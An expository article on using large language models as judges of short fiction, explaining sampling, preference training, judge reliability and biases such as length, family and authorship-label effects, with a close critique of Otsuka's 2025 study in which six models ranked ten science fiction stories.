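# Ranking short fiction with language models: prompts, ties and what the rankings show

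## How language models are asked to judge fiction

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing. When asked to rank ten short stories, the model lists them from best to worst, usually with a few lines of comment on each that a reviewer might have written.

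Some people ask language models to rank stories because they want to know which stories are better and need a cheap substitute for human readers. Others want to learn about the model. Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, had six models rank ten stories and treated the results as signs of values the models had acquired in training.

### Prompts, sessions and temperature

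The prompt is the text that the user gives the model. In a ranking study, it contains the stories, the instructions and often a role, such as "You are a literary critic". The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A story that scores 88 on one run might therefore score 85 on another, even with the same prompt.

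Temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen. The model computes a number z for each possible token, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a story has a 60% chance of scoring 85 and a 40% chance of scoring 88. At T = 0.5 those chances become 69% and 31%, and at T = 2 they become 55% and 45%. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

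High temperatures can damage longer texts. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) raised the temperature of a small story-writing model from 1.0 to 1.3. In one of the resulting stories, a map shows a river that, in the next line, has been gone for centuries. They read four pairs of stories without knowing which temperature had produced each story, and preferred the one written at 1.0 every time.

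A session is one fresh run of the same prompt, with no memory of earlier runs, so the model can't copy its previous ranking. Rankings may still differ between sessions because the model samples its output anew each time. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that variation, but it doesn't make the ranking any better.

### How training could produce habits of judgment

A model trained to predict text has processed many book reviews and may have picked up some of the reviewers' habits of praise. Developers then train it further on human feedback. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the second model and trains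 the language model directly on the compared pairs.

Both methods commonly model the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is the quality of an answer and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This treats every vote as noisy evidence of quality. If all the voters like long answers, the formula can only account for that preference through r, so length counts as quality.

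In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) deliberately introduced such a bias. They signed answers with first names associated with a gender and a race, and simulated sixty annotators who tended to prefer some of those names. Before DPO, the model was equally likely to sign with either kind of name. Afterwards, it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96. A model learned real annotators' preference for longer answers in the same way.

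That experiment concerns what a model writes, which may not match what it prefers as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested both writing and judging. They took two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at three successive stages of training: the base model, which only predicts text, then a version trained to imitate example answers, then a version trained with DPO. Models at every stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Over training, the writing grew more predictable, by 7 to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr, as measured by an outside model. Nik Khah and Bahreini detected no shift towards predictable stories when they asked the models which story was better, although their data do not rule out a shift of about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

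When asked which story was "more creative", the fully trained judges favored longer stories more than their base models had, and their answers depended more on which story came first. Every trained judge also failed a simple check on that question, which required them to prefer a story to the same words in scrambled order. One Zephyr version picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. All the trained judges passed when the question used "better" instead of "more creative".

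So training can change how a model judges, though not necessarily in the direction its writing suggests. The experiment used models with seven billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and did not trace any habit to the tastes of particular human annotators. Knowing that a model was trained on human feedback is not enough to show that its rankings reflect that feedback.

### The critic as instrument and as object of study

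When a model critic is used to measure the quality of fiction, the question is whether its scores are accurate. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a typical prompt for grading stories from 0 to 100 while another model learns to write them. It tells the grader to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and to make even differences of one or two points meaningful. The writer of such a prompt decides what counts as good fiction and hopes the model applies those standards accurately.

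*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies two terms from the social sciences to such judges. Reliability is how stable a measurement is when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is reliable but not valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in seven model judges. They made some edits to texts that should leave a verdict alone and others that should change it. The judges scored 0.945 for stability under the first kind of edit and only 0.319 for responding to the second.

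Researchers can also study the model judges themselves, without needing to know which text is better. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in ninety-nine styles, with versions by GPT-4. They asked 13 models which passage better fitted a named style. The models chose the GPT-4 passage 29.8% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped. The passages were the same, so the 34.3-point shift came from how the models responded to the labels. Human participants shifted by 13.7 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this bias against text labelled as AI-written during training, but the label experiment does not test that explanation.

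In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to select from 200 possible requirements for a story, rather than judge finished stories. The requirements covered style, events, characters and setting. The models picked style requirements 1.78 times as often as requirements about events. Asking models to select requirements has an advantage over studying the stories they write, because a weak plot could reflect either indifference to plot or an inability to build one.

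The same ranking needs different evidence in the two cases. In an invented example, a model ranks "The Orchard" first, "The Ferry" second and "The Signal" third. A magazine editor who wants to publish one of them needs to know whether experienced readers would also choose "The Orchard" and whether the model agrees with such readers on other sets of stories, but doesn't need to know why it agrees.

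A researcher concludes from the same ranking that the model values quiet domestic fiction. Agreement with readers barely supports this claim. If everyone puts "The Orchard" first, it may just be the best of the three stories, in which case its rank reveals nothing peculiar to the model. The researcher has to show that the ranking stays the same when the stories are reordered in the prompt, that "The Orchard" did not win by being the longest, and that a more dramatic rewrite of the same plot ranks lower. A model that disagreed with every human reader would be useless to the editor, but it might be the most interesting one to the researcher.

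*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) argues that checking candidate judges only against human preferences can hide the peculiarities of individual models.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same data to describe model judges and to build a better instrument. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of general chatbot answers, overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. They first estimated how much weight each attribute carried in each judge's overall choices. They then refitted the weights to outside reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. For one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split eight to eleven on which was better. Yet all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 with a stable opinion on insight found the other more insightful. Two critics may therefore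 notice the same things in stories but rank them differently, which can't be seen from the rankings alone.

### Three response formats

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) divides judging by language models into pointwise, pairwise and listwise forms. Listwise judging yields a complete ranking when the model has to put every item in order.

In pointwise scoring, the model scores each story without seeing the others. "The Orchard" might get 88, while "The Ferry" and "The Signal" each get 84. Ties like this are common, especially on short scales. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether models can judge how well a chatbot uses what it knows about a person, scored answers from 1 to 5 and found ties in 35.9% of its pairs.

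In pairwise comparison, researchers show the model two stories and ask which is better. Ranking n stories this way takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten stories need 45, or 90 if researchers are careful and run each pair in both orders. If "The Orchard" beats both "The Ferry" and "The Signal", and "The Ferry" beats "The Signal", the results form a ranking. But if "The Signal" beats "The Orchard" and the other two results stay the same, the stories form a circle and none of them is best.

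For a complete ranking, the model receives all three stories in one prompt and must order them without ties. It ranks "The Orchard" first, "The Ferry" second and "The Signal" third. This format prevents circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the ranking does not show whether the model would have given different scores to "The Ferry" and "The Signal", which tied at 84. Otsuka combined formats by asking the model to score every story in one answer without ties.

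### Comparing two rankings by hand

Spearman's rho measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. For n stories without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose the same model ranks five stories in two sessions:

| Story | Session 1 | Session 2 | Difference | Squared |
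|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orchard | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| The Ferry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The Signal | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| The Harbour | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Winter Guest | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8. With n = 5, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so rho = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. "The Signal" moved only two places, but its squared difference is 4, half the total.

With only five stories, a value of 0.6 could arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 agree with the first session at least this well, so a model that shuffled the stories at random would reach 0.6 or better about one time in six.

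Kendall's tau, the other usual measure, compares the order of each pair of stories in the two sessions. Seven of the ten pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Rho and tau run on different scales, so a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another. The short formula for rho doesn't hold when a ranking contains ties. Researchers usually give tied stories the average of the places they occupy, then compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

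### From automatic story evaluation to model critics

Programs wrote stories long before language models existed. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) traces them to SAGA II, which in 1960 assembled short Western plays by choosing at random among prepared branches. In 1977, TALE-SPIN simulated characters who made plans to satisfy needs such as hunger or friendship.

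Researchers long scored machine-generated stories automatically with measures borrowed from other language tasks. BLEU, from 2002, and ROUGE, from 2004, count the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. This makes some sense for translation, but two good stories on the same theme may share hardly any phrases. Studies in 2020 and 2022 found that automatic measures correlated only weakly with human ratings of stories. The 2022 study introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories with human ratings for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

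Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, then had language models rate the HANNA stories from 1 to 5 on the same six criteria. They tried four prompts, ranging from a simple request for a rating to one with detailed guidelines, and ran each three times. The models of the time agreed very well with people about which story-writing programs were better on average. Their agreement about individual stories was moderate to weak, and detailed guidelines did not reliably help. Averaging over many stories cancels out errors that remain when ranking ten single stories.

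*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) later provided a stricter test of model judges. It contains 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with human preferences, and anyone can check a model's judgments against those preferences. Liu and colleagues doubt that a single benchmark for "narrative quality" is worth pursuing, and recommend measuring individual attributes of a narrative instead. Otsuka used no human ratings and reported the differences between the models as the result.

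## A worked case: six models rank ten science fiction stories

Otsuka, an independent researcher, published the study in July 2025. Its central question was whether different language models have consistent "evaluation profiles", meaning stable patterns and preferences in how they judge literary works.

Otsuka cites two earlier tests, though with the wrong authors and subtitles, and objects that neither examines how models evaluate stories as readers. *LFED* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2024) measures how well models understand fiction, using 1,304 questions about 95 works. ChatGPT answered 57.08% of them correctly. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) grades what models write, using a critic model trained for the task.

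### The stories and the judges

People wrote the ten stories in Japanese with help from ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 then translated them all into English in one session, using the same prompt each time. The stories run from 1,279 to 3,832 words and total about 23,000. Otsuka labels them A to J and does not describe their plots.

The stories were new, so neither they nor reviews of them could have been in any model's training data. Otsuka chose science fiction, expecting its future settings and invented technology to make it less dependent on national culture than stories about families or romance. All the judges received the same translation, so their skill with Japanese did not affect their scores. ChatGPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 did not serve as judges because they would have been scoring their own work, but later models from the same two companies did serve.

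The six judges were ChatGPT-4.5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NotebookLM from Google, Grok 3 from xAI, and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Each ranked all ten stories in seven sessions on 23 May 2025, which makes 42 rankings and 420 scores. Using a single day reduced the risk that a company would change its model partway through. Otsuka acknowledges that running the sessions so close together also carries risks, since a platform might reuse stored results. The paper also mentions "evaluation fatigue", in which answers become rigid after many repetitions, but this would only be possible if the sessions weren't really separate and a model retained information from earlier ones.

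Otsuka used five of the systems through ordinary browser pages, which neither showed the temperature nor allowed changes to it. Otsuka kept the sessions separate by using temporary chats, new chats or new notebooks. Only Gemini, which ran in Google's developer console, showed its settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a seed of 0. A seed is the number software uses to generate random choices, and reusing it normally produces the same choices. Yet Gemini's rankings varied more between sessions than any other system's, and Otsuka doesn't explain why.

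NotebookLM is an application that uses a Gemini model to answer questions about documents. Google announced on 2 May 2025 that its chat function ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Android Central's *NotebookLM gets Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025). Li's *NotebookLM is powered by Gemini 2.5 Flash* notes that it had previously used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Android Central's *NotebookLM is now powered by Gemini 3* (2025) dates the next change to December 2025. NotebookLM was therefore almost certainly running a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the day of the study, though the reports don't identify which one. The Gemini judge was a preview of the same model, dated 20 May 2025 on Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* page.

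These two systems were the most and the least consistent of the six. They probably shared a model family, so the software around the model may explain much of the gap. For example, the systems may have passed the stories to the model differently. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of document tools for journalists, NotebookLM used retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model, while Gemini processed every document in full. Otsuka's paper does not specify how the stories were loaded, but if they were uploaded as documents, NotebookLM may have ranked them from extracts.

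### The prompt

The prompt begins "You are a literary critic" and instructs the model to give each story a single score out of 100, based on four criteria: narrative structure and cohesion, originality of the concept or theme, emotional and aesthetic resonance, and overall literary quality. It doesn't specify how much each criterion counts.

The highest and lowest scores must be at least 10 points apart, and every story must get a different score, a rule that the prompt repeats in four places. Otsuka wanted a complete ranking from every session so that the rankings could be compared precisely. The model has to return a table with each story's letter, its score and a comment of two or three sentences that does not summarise the story. The prompt leaves out the titles so that they cannot influence the scores.

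The prompt's instruction to judge each story independently is hard to reconcile with the no-ties rule, because a model can only avoid a tie by taking the other stories' scores into account. The study had no comparison sessions that allowed ties.

Otsuka kept the role to one line on purpose. If the prompt had asked for a feminist reading, or had told the model to count originality double, the ranking might only have shown that the model follows instructions. Without such directions, Otsuka argues, the ranking reveals an "implicit value system" that the model acquired in training. Otsuka acknowledges that a minimal prompt also makes it hard to explore any particular critical angle.

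However, the four criteria are also instructions, so a model that rewards originality under this prompt is following instructions. Otsuka used only one prompt and would have needed at least one more, with different criteria, to separate the model's own standards from the prompt's. The paper also does not report whether the stories were shuffled. If they always appeared in order from A to J, a story's position in the prompt might partly explain why a system ranked it highly every time.

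### How consistent the rankings were

Otsuka first checked how well each system's seven sessions agreed with one another. In the table below, Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the seven sessions' average and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. Mean rho is the average Spearman correlation across the 21 pairs of sessions. The last column shows how many pairs had a statistically significant correlation after a correction for multiple tests.

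| System | Alpha | Mean rho | Significant pairs (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |

NotebookLM produced the same ranking seven times, while Gemini's rankings had almost nothing in common. For the systems in between, alpha overstates how closely individual sessions agreed, because it rises with the number of sessions. o3, for example, had an alpha of 0.81 but an average correlation between sessions of only 0.40.

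A second set of tests shows the same order. NotebookLM's scores differed significantly in all 45 comparisons, Grok 3's in 35, Sonnet 4's in 24, o3's in 10, ChatGPT-4.5's in 4 and Gemini's in 1. Otsuka describes these as comparisons between sessions, but seven sessions make only 21 pairs, while ten stories make 45. The tests therefore seem to measure whether a system reliably scored one story above another. If so, Gemini could reliably separate only one pair.

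Otsuka also reports how often each system's sessions agreed on the top three and bottom three stories, but does not define the measure. Gemini gets 85.7% for both, which is puzzling because its rankings barely correlate.

### Which stories did well

The stories' average scores over all 42 sessions ranged from 80.0 (Story J) to 87.8 (Story B). Nine of the ten averages were within 4.5 points of each other, and Stories F and G tied at 85.4. Individual scores varied much more, from 48 to 94 for Story A and from 76 to 97 for Story C.

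Otsuka measured the spread of each story's scores by their variance, which is roughly the average squared distance from the story's mean. The variance was 111.8 for Story A and 24.9 for Story D, a 4.5-fold difference. The paper presents this ratio as applying to standardised scores, which correct for unusually harsh or generous sessions. But the standardised variances range only from 0.50 for Story C to 1.26 for Story G, a ratio of about 2.5. Otsuka leaves the question of why some stories were more divisive than others for later research.

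Otsuka used principal component analysis to look for structure in the disagreements. Each session is a list of ten scores, and the analysis finds a few patterns of ten scores that can be mixed in different amounts to approximate every session. Four patterns accounted for 76.32% of the variance (28.15%, 19.42%, 16.39% and 12.37%). The first largely follows NotebookLM, whose ranking appears in the analysis seven times, unchanged. The second largely follows Grok 3, and the third Sonnet 4.

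The paper has no table of each system's rankings, but a reader can approximate them by combining the four patterns it lists, using the reported strength of each pattern in every session. NotebookLM ranked Story I first and Story B second, with Stories A and G just above Story J, which came last. Grok 3 put G and A at the top and E and F at the bottom. Sonnet 4 ranked B near the top and H last, although NotebookLM ranked H about third.

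Grok 3 ranked stories A and G highest, but NotebookLM ranked them near the bottom. These stories also have the two largest standardised variances. At least part of that variance comes from the difference between the two systems' rankings, each of which was steady, so a high variance doesn't necessarily mean that any single system ranked a story inconsistently.

### Clusters and characteristic words

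Otsuka then used two methods to sort the 42 sessions into groups, or clusters, according to the four patterns. Silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1, measure how much closer sessions are to their own group than to the nearest other group. With k-means, the score was highest for four groups, at 0.420, and was 0.418 for five. With hierarchical clustering, it was 0.417 for five groups and highest, at 0.421, for seven, the largest number tried. Otsuka chose five groups, partly because they were easier to interpret.

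All seven Grok 3 sessions formed a group of their own. The Sonnet 4 and o3 sessions were spread over several groups, which Otsuka takes to mean that one model can show different profiles in different sessions. The paper numbers the groups from 0 in some passages and from 1 in others, so the Grok 3 group appears as both cluster 3 and cluster 4.

Otsuka analyzed the comments with TF-IDF, which scores a word highly when it is frequent in one set of texts but less common in the others. The table lists each system's top three words and Otsuka's interpretation of its vocabulary.

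| System | Top three words | Otsuka's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | emotional, resonance, cohesion | Harmony between emotion and logic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | human, concept, unsettling | Creativity and the boundaries of human existence |
| NotebookLM | human, consciousness, resonant | Philosophical and psychological depth |
| o3 | emotional, exposition, prose | Beauty of style that evokes emotion |
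| Grok 3 | emotional, literary, concept | Literary resonance |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | emotional, human, philosophical | Philosophy and emotional resonance |

The lists overlap a good deal, with "emotional" in first place for four of the six systems. Some of the vocabulary comes from the prompt, whose criteria include four of ChatGPT-4.5's top five words (emotional, resonance, cohesion and originality).

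### From profiles to critical schools

Otsuka concludes that language models may have individual characteristics "similar to human critical schools, rather than functioning as neutral benchmarkers". A critical school is a group of critics who share a view of what matters in a text. Marxist critics, for example, focus on class and economic power. Otsuka connects this conclusion to reader-response theory, which holds that meaning comes from the interaction between a text and its reader. On this view, the six different rankings are all legitimate readings, so there is no need to ask which is correct.

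The comparison to schools of criticism fits some models better than others. Grok 3 ranked the stories in much the same order every time, as a critic with settled principles might. Gemini's ranking in one session barely predicted its ranking in the next, so it is hard to see what critical principles it would represent.

Otsuka acknowledges several limits. The sample is small and covers one genre, one translation and one day. Otsuka observed finished systems without varying their temperature or training, so the study cannot show what caused the differences between them. Some of the consistency may also come from the platforms, for instance through cached answers. Otsuka leaves tests with other critical prompts and a comparison with human readers to future research.

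No one can now run those tests on the same six systems. Google set 15 July 2025 as the end date for the Gemini preview, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Sonnet 4 as retired since June 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give June and August 2026 as the planned dates for removing GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT, where Otsuka used them. NotebookLM now runs on a newer model, and Woodward (2026) announced its change of name in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*.

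Grok 3 is the easiest of the six models to get wrong when repeating the study. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, programs that request Grok 3 after 15 May 2026 get Grok 4.3 instead, with no change to their code, so a researcher could finish without noticing that the model had changed. However, Otsuka deposited the original data in Zenodo, a public research archive.

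## Choosing the stories

A researcher who repeats Otsuka's study with current models has to choose between published stories and new ones. Published stories come with prizes and reviews, so the researcher can compare the model's ranking with what critics thought. But the model's training data may include both the stories and their reviews, so a famous story might rank first because of its reputation.

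New stories avoid this problem, but they have no outside measure of quality, such as a prize list, to check a model's ranking against. Otsuka acknowledges this drawback and adds that writing good new stories in several genres is expensive. But the researcher owns the rights and can control length and theme.

New stories can also end up in training data. Otsuka's data are now public, and if the deposit includes the texts, later models may have trained on them. One compromise is to use magazine stories published after the judge's training data ends. An editor has selected these, though that is a weaker signal of quality than a prize. The researcher also has to make sure the model can't search the web.

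### When the model knows the story

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) collected 30 short texts in six tiers of quality, five to a tier, from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to anonymous forum posts. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, scored each text and assigned it to a tier. Its reasoning identified the author or the work for four of the five literary texts, two of the five pieces of prestige journalism, and none of the texts in the lower four tiers.

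The four recognised literary texts averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. Five texts are far too few to show that recognition raises scores. Six is also a minimum count of recognitions, since a model can recognise a passage without naming the author in its reasoning.

To test recognition more directly, Moëll wrote five pastiches, one in each novelist's style but with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8.

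That gap would measure the effect of recognition only if the pastiches were as good as the originals, and Moëll says they are worse. A pastiche of Woolf may score two points lower because the model doesn't recognise it or because Woolf was a better writer, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

The individual scores are weak evidence on whether recognition caused the gap. In a first single run, the unrecognised Baldwin passage and its pastiche both scored 8, which fits that explanation. But the Morrison passage, which the model did recognise, also tied with its pastiche, at 9. Over the five later runs, the Morrison pastiche averaged 9.0 and the Kazuo Ishiguro pastiche 5.8. Both were unknown texts by the same writer, yet they differed by 3.2 points, about twice the gap that recognition is supposed to explain. Fame doesn't guarantee a high score either, since famous passages lost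 points when Moëll deliberately damaged them.

A cleaner test would compare famous and obscure texts of equal quality. Moëll suggests using accomplished authors outside the canon. Readers who know none of the texts could first confirm that the two groups are about equally good.

Models can often identify a famous work even after the title and author's name are removed or the text is translated. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on excerpts from 20 books, including new translations into six languages with little text online, such as Yoruba and Tahitian. GPT-4o named the author and title of 69% of the newly translated excerpts. A little-known magazine story is probably harder to identify, but the researcher can check by asking the model to name the author and title in a separate session after all scoring is finished.

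### Stories written with AI

The cheapest way to get new stories is to have a language model write or help write them. Unfortunately, model judges often prefer such stories.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent models. The raters, 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who had written them. The human readers saw little difference, rating the AI stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every AI story a 5, so those scores can't be used to rank the AI stories.

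Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories and favoured text by other companies' models. They suggest that the judge favours text resembling its learned patterns, and the stories that Llama could predict more easily did score higher on every quality, even surprise. That relationship disappeared among the AI stories alone, though, so predictability may be just one of many ways in which the two groups differed.

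In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) found a larger gap with much shorter texts. They asked 60 people and 60 models for stories of about five sentences, each built around three given words. On a five-point scale for creativity, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the AI stories an average of 1.85 points higher than the human ones. Members of the public also preferred the AI stories, by 1.19 points, but two graduate students with creative writing experience preferred the human ones by 1.25.

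The AI stories were longer, and the number of different words in a story was the best positive predictor of the model judges' ratings. The AI stories also resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. A critic may therefore find little difference between the stories in a set written entirely by models.

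Models don't always prefer machine text. When Haverals and Martin hid who wrote each passage, 13 models chose GPT-4's version over Queneau's 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. However, those models were judging fit to a named style, not creativity, and Queneau's writing is harder to beat than the average Reddit user's.

If every story in a set has had the same amount of help from AI, a general bias toward machine-written text should raise all the scores without changing the ranking. The bias could change the ranking if some stories had more help than others.

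### Judges from the same family

A model might also favour text written by itself or by other models from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that often picks such text may be right that it is better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem using chatbot answers from four model families. Each judge saw answers from a related model and from the other families, but never its own. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set. The Qwen judge gave them 62.0% support and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the family effect, which is the difference between the two, was 7.6 percentage points. The effect was just as large for Yi's answers, which were the weakest. The Yi judge gave them 49.7% support and the other judges gave them 42.1%. Across the four families, the effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

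Familiarity may be part of the explanation. The judges assigned roughly twice as much probability per token to text from related models as to other text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Other studies disagree about how common the effect is:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical answers. Judges put their own family's answers 1.27 places closer to the top than other judges did, though that average includes each judge's own answers. When the prompt gave no criteria, seven of the eight still favoured their own.
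- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored their relatives higher after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to fiction, although its judges compared feedback on stories and not the stories themselves. Gemma favoured its own family by 3.8 points and Llama by 2.6, but Qwen marked its family down by 2.8.
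- Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. Every model liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 points, which could be chance. For film summaries, the nearest thing to stories, it was 5.4 points, also within the range of chance.

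Family preference is therefore usually a few points, and some models don't show it. But a few points can matter when the stories are close in quality, as Otsuka's were.

Otsuka's panel excluded the two co-writing models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so neither judged its own work directly. But three of the six judges were closely related to them: ChatGPT-4.5 and o3 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Sonnet 4 also read the stories only in English translations by its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7.

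Whether this affected the rankings depends on how the help was divided. If ChatGPT-4o wrote much of Story G and little of Story H, the OpenAI judges might have favoured G for that reason. Otsuka doesn't report each model's share in each story, so nobody can test this properly.

If a preference for ChatGPT-4o's contributions dominated the scores, ChatGPT-4.5 and o3 should have ranked the stories similarly. But their average rankings, roughly reconstructed from the four patterns Otsuka published, have a Spearman correlation of about −0.1. o3 ranked Story G first and Story H ninth, while ChatGPT-4.5 ranked H second and G eighth. So there is no sign of a strong shared preference, though a weak one could easily be hidden, especially since ChatGPT-4.5's rankings barely agreed from one session to the next.

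### Telling the model who wrote a story

Models that prefer AI writing when they don't know its source tend to mark it down when they do.

For *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had ChatGPT write three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. They then told four models that the author was a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Each model filled in the same questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and author, which gave 3,600 responses across the four models. On a five-point scale for whether a story could win a literary prize, the models' average rating was 3.09 for a human author, 2.35 for an AI and 2.71 for the two together. On a seven-point scale for beauty, the averages were 5.34, 4.92 and 5.25, so stories labeled as joint work scored nearly as high as those labeled as human. The models answered factual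 questions, such as whether a story contained violence, in much the same way under all three labels.

The label experiment by Haverals and Martin, described earlier, found the same dislike of text labelled as AI-written. The label's wording made little difference, and even "written by an award-winning AI" didn't remove the penalty. The effect also held when 14 models judged one another's writing.

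One exercise was a science fiction version of Queneau's anecdote about a quarrel on a bus. Queneau's version has Martians and untranslatable words like "vrxtz", while GPT-4's turns the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a space jacket. With no labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 78.9% of the time. They chose it 46.2% of the time when the versions were correctly labelled as human or AI, and 84.6% of the time when the labels were swapped. The reasons they gave also changed, with Claude Sonnet 4 praising Queneau's invented vocabulary when it was labelled as human writing and calling it excessive when it was labelled as AI writing.

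A researcher can't use a label to cancel out a preference for AI text, because nobody knows in advance how large either effect will be for a given story. It's safer to say nothing about the author, as Otsuka did, which also means removing bylines, authors' notes and file names that hint at the author.

### Translation and genre

Otsuka used a single English translation so that all the judges read the same text, but this meant they ranked Sonnet 3.7's versions rather than the Japanese stories. A story that depends on dialect or wordplay may lose more in translation than one that depends on a clever premise, and would then rank lower because of the translation. Having the judges read the Japanese versions might have revealed this, but Otsuka did not do so.

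Every story should be translated by the same method. Tutone and colleagues offered their readers, 91% of them native Italian speakers, both English and Italian versions. Each AI author translated its own stories, but Gemini translated all the human ones, so readers who chose Italian were comparing translators as well as authors. Writing and judging in one language, as Rospocher and colleagues did, avoids this problem but limits the findings to that language.

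Genre involves a similar trade-off. Science fiction may work better across cultures, but a model's rankings of it may not predict how it ranks domestic realism. Genres also have their own conventions. In the bus exercise, human readers who weren't shown labels split evenly between Queneau's strange version and GPT-4's conventional one, while the models strongly preferred the conventional one. This was only one exercise, but it suggests that models may judge science fiction differently from human readers.

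Mixing genres also makes a ranking harder to interpret. If the only ghost story in a set comes last, the model may rank ghost stories low in general, or it may rank only that one low. Distinguishing between the two requires several stories in each genre.

### Length, range and number

Because model judges can reward length, the stories in a set should be roughly the same length. Otsuka's longest story, B, has three times as many words as the shortest, H. Story B came first on average, but Story D, the second shortest, came second. Across all ten stories, the Spearman correlation between word count and average score is about 0.29, which might reflect a mild preference for longer stories or just chance.

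Ten stories are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation. At the usual 5% level, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant with ten stories, 0.45 with twenty and 0.36 with thirty. Running more sessions doesn't lower these thresholds, because the sessions all use the same stories. However, a larger set requires longer prompts or more comparisons. Twenty stories of the average length in Otsuka's set would fill a prompt of about 46,000 words, and comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons, instead of 45 for ten stories.

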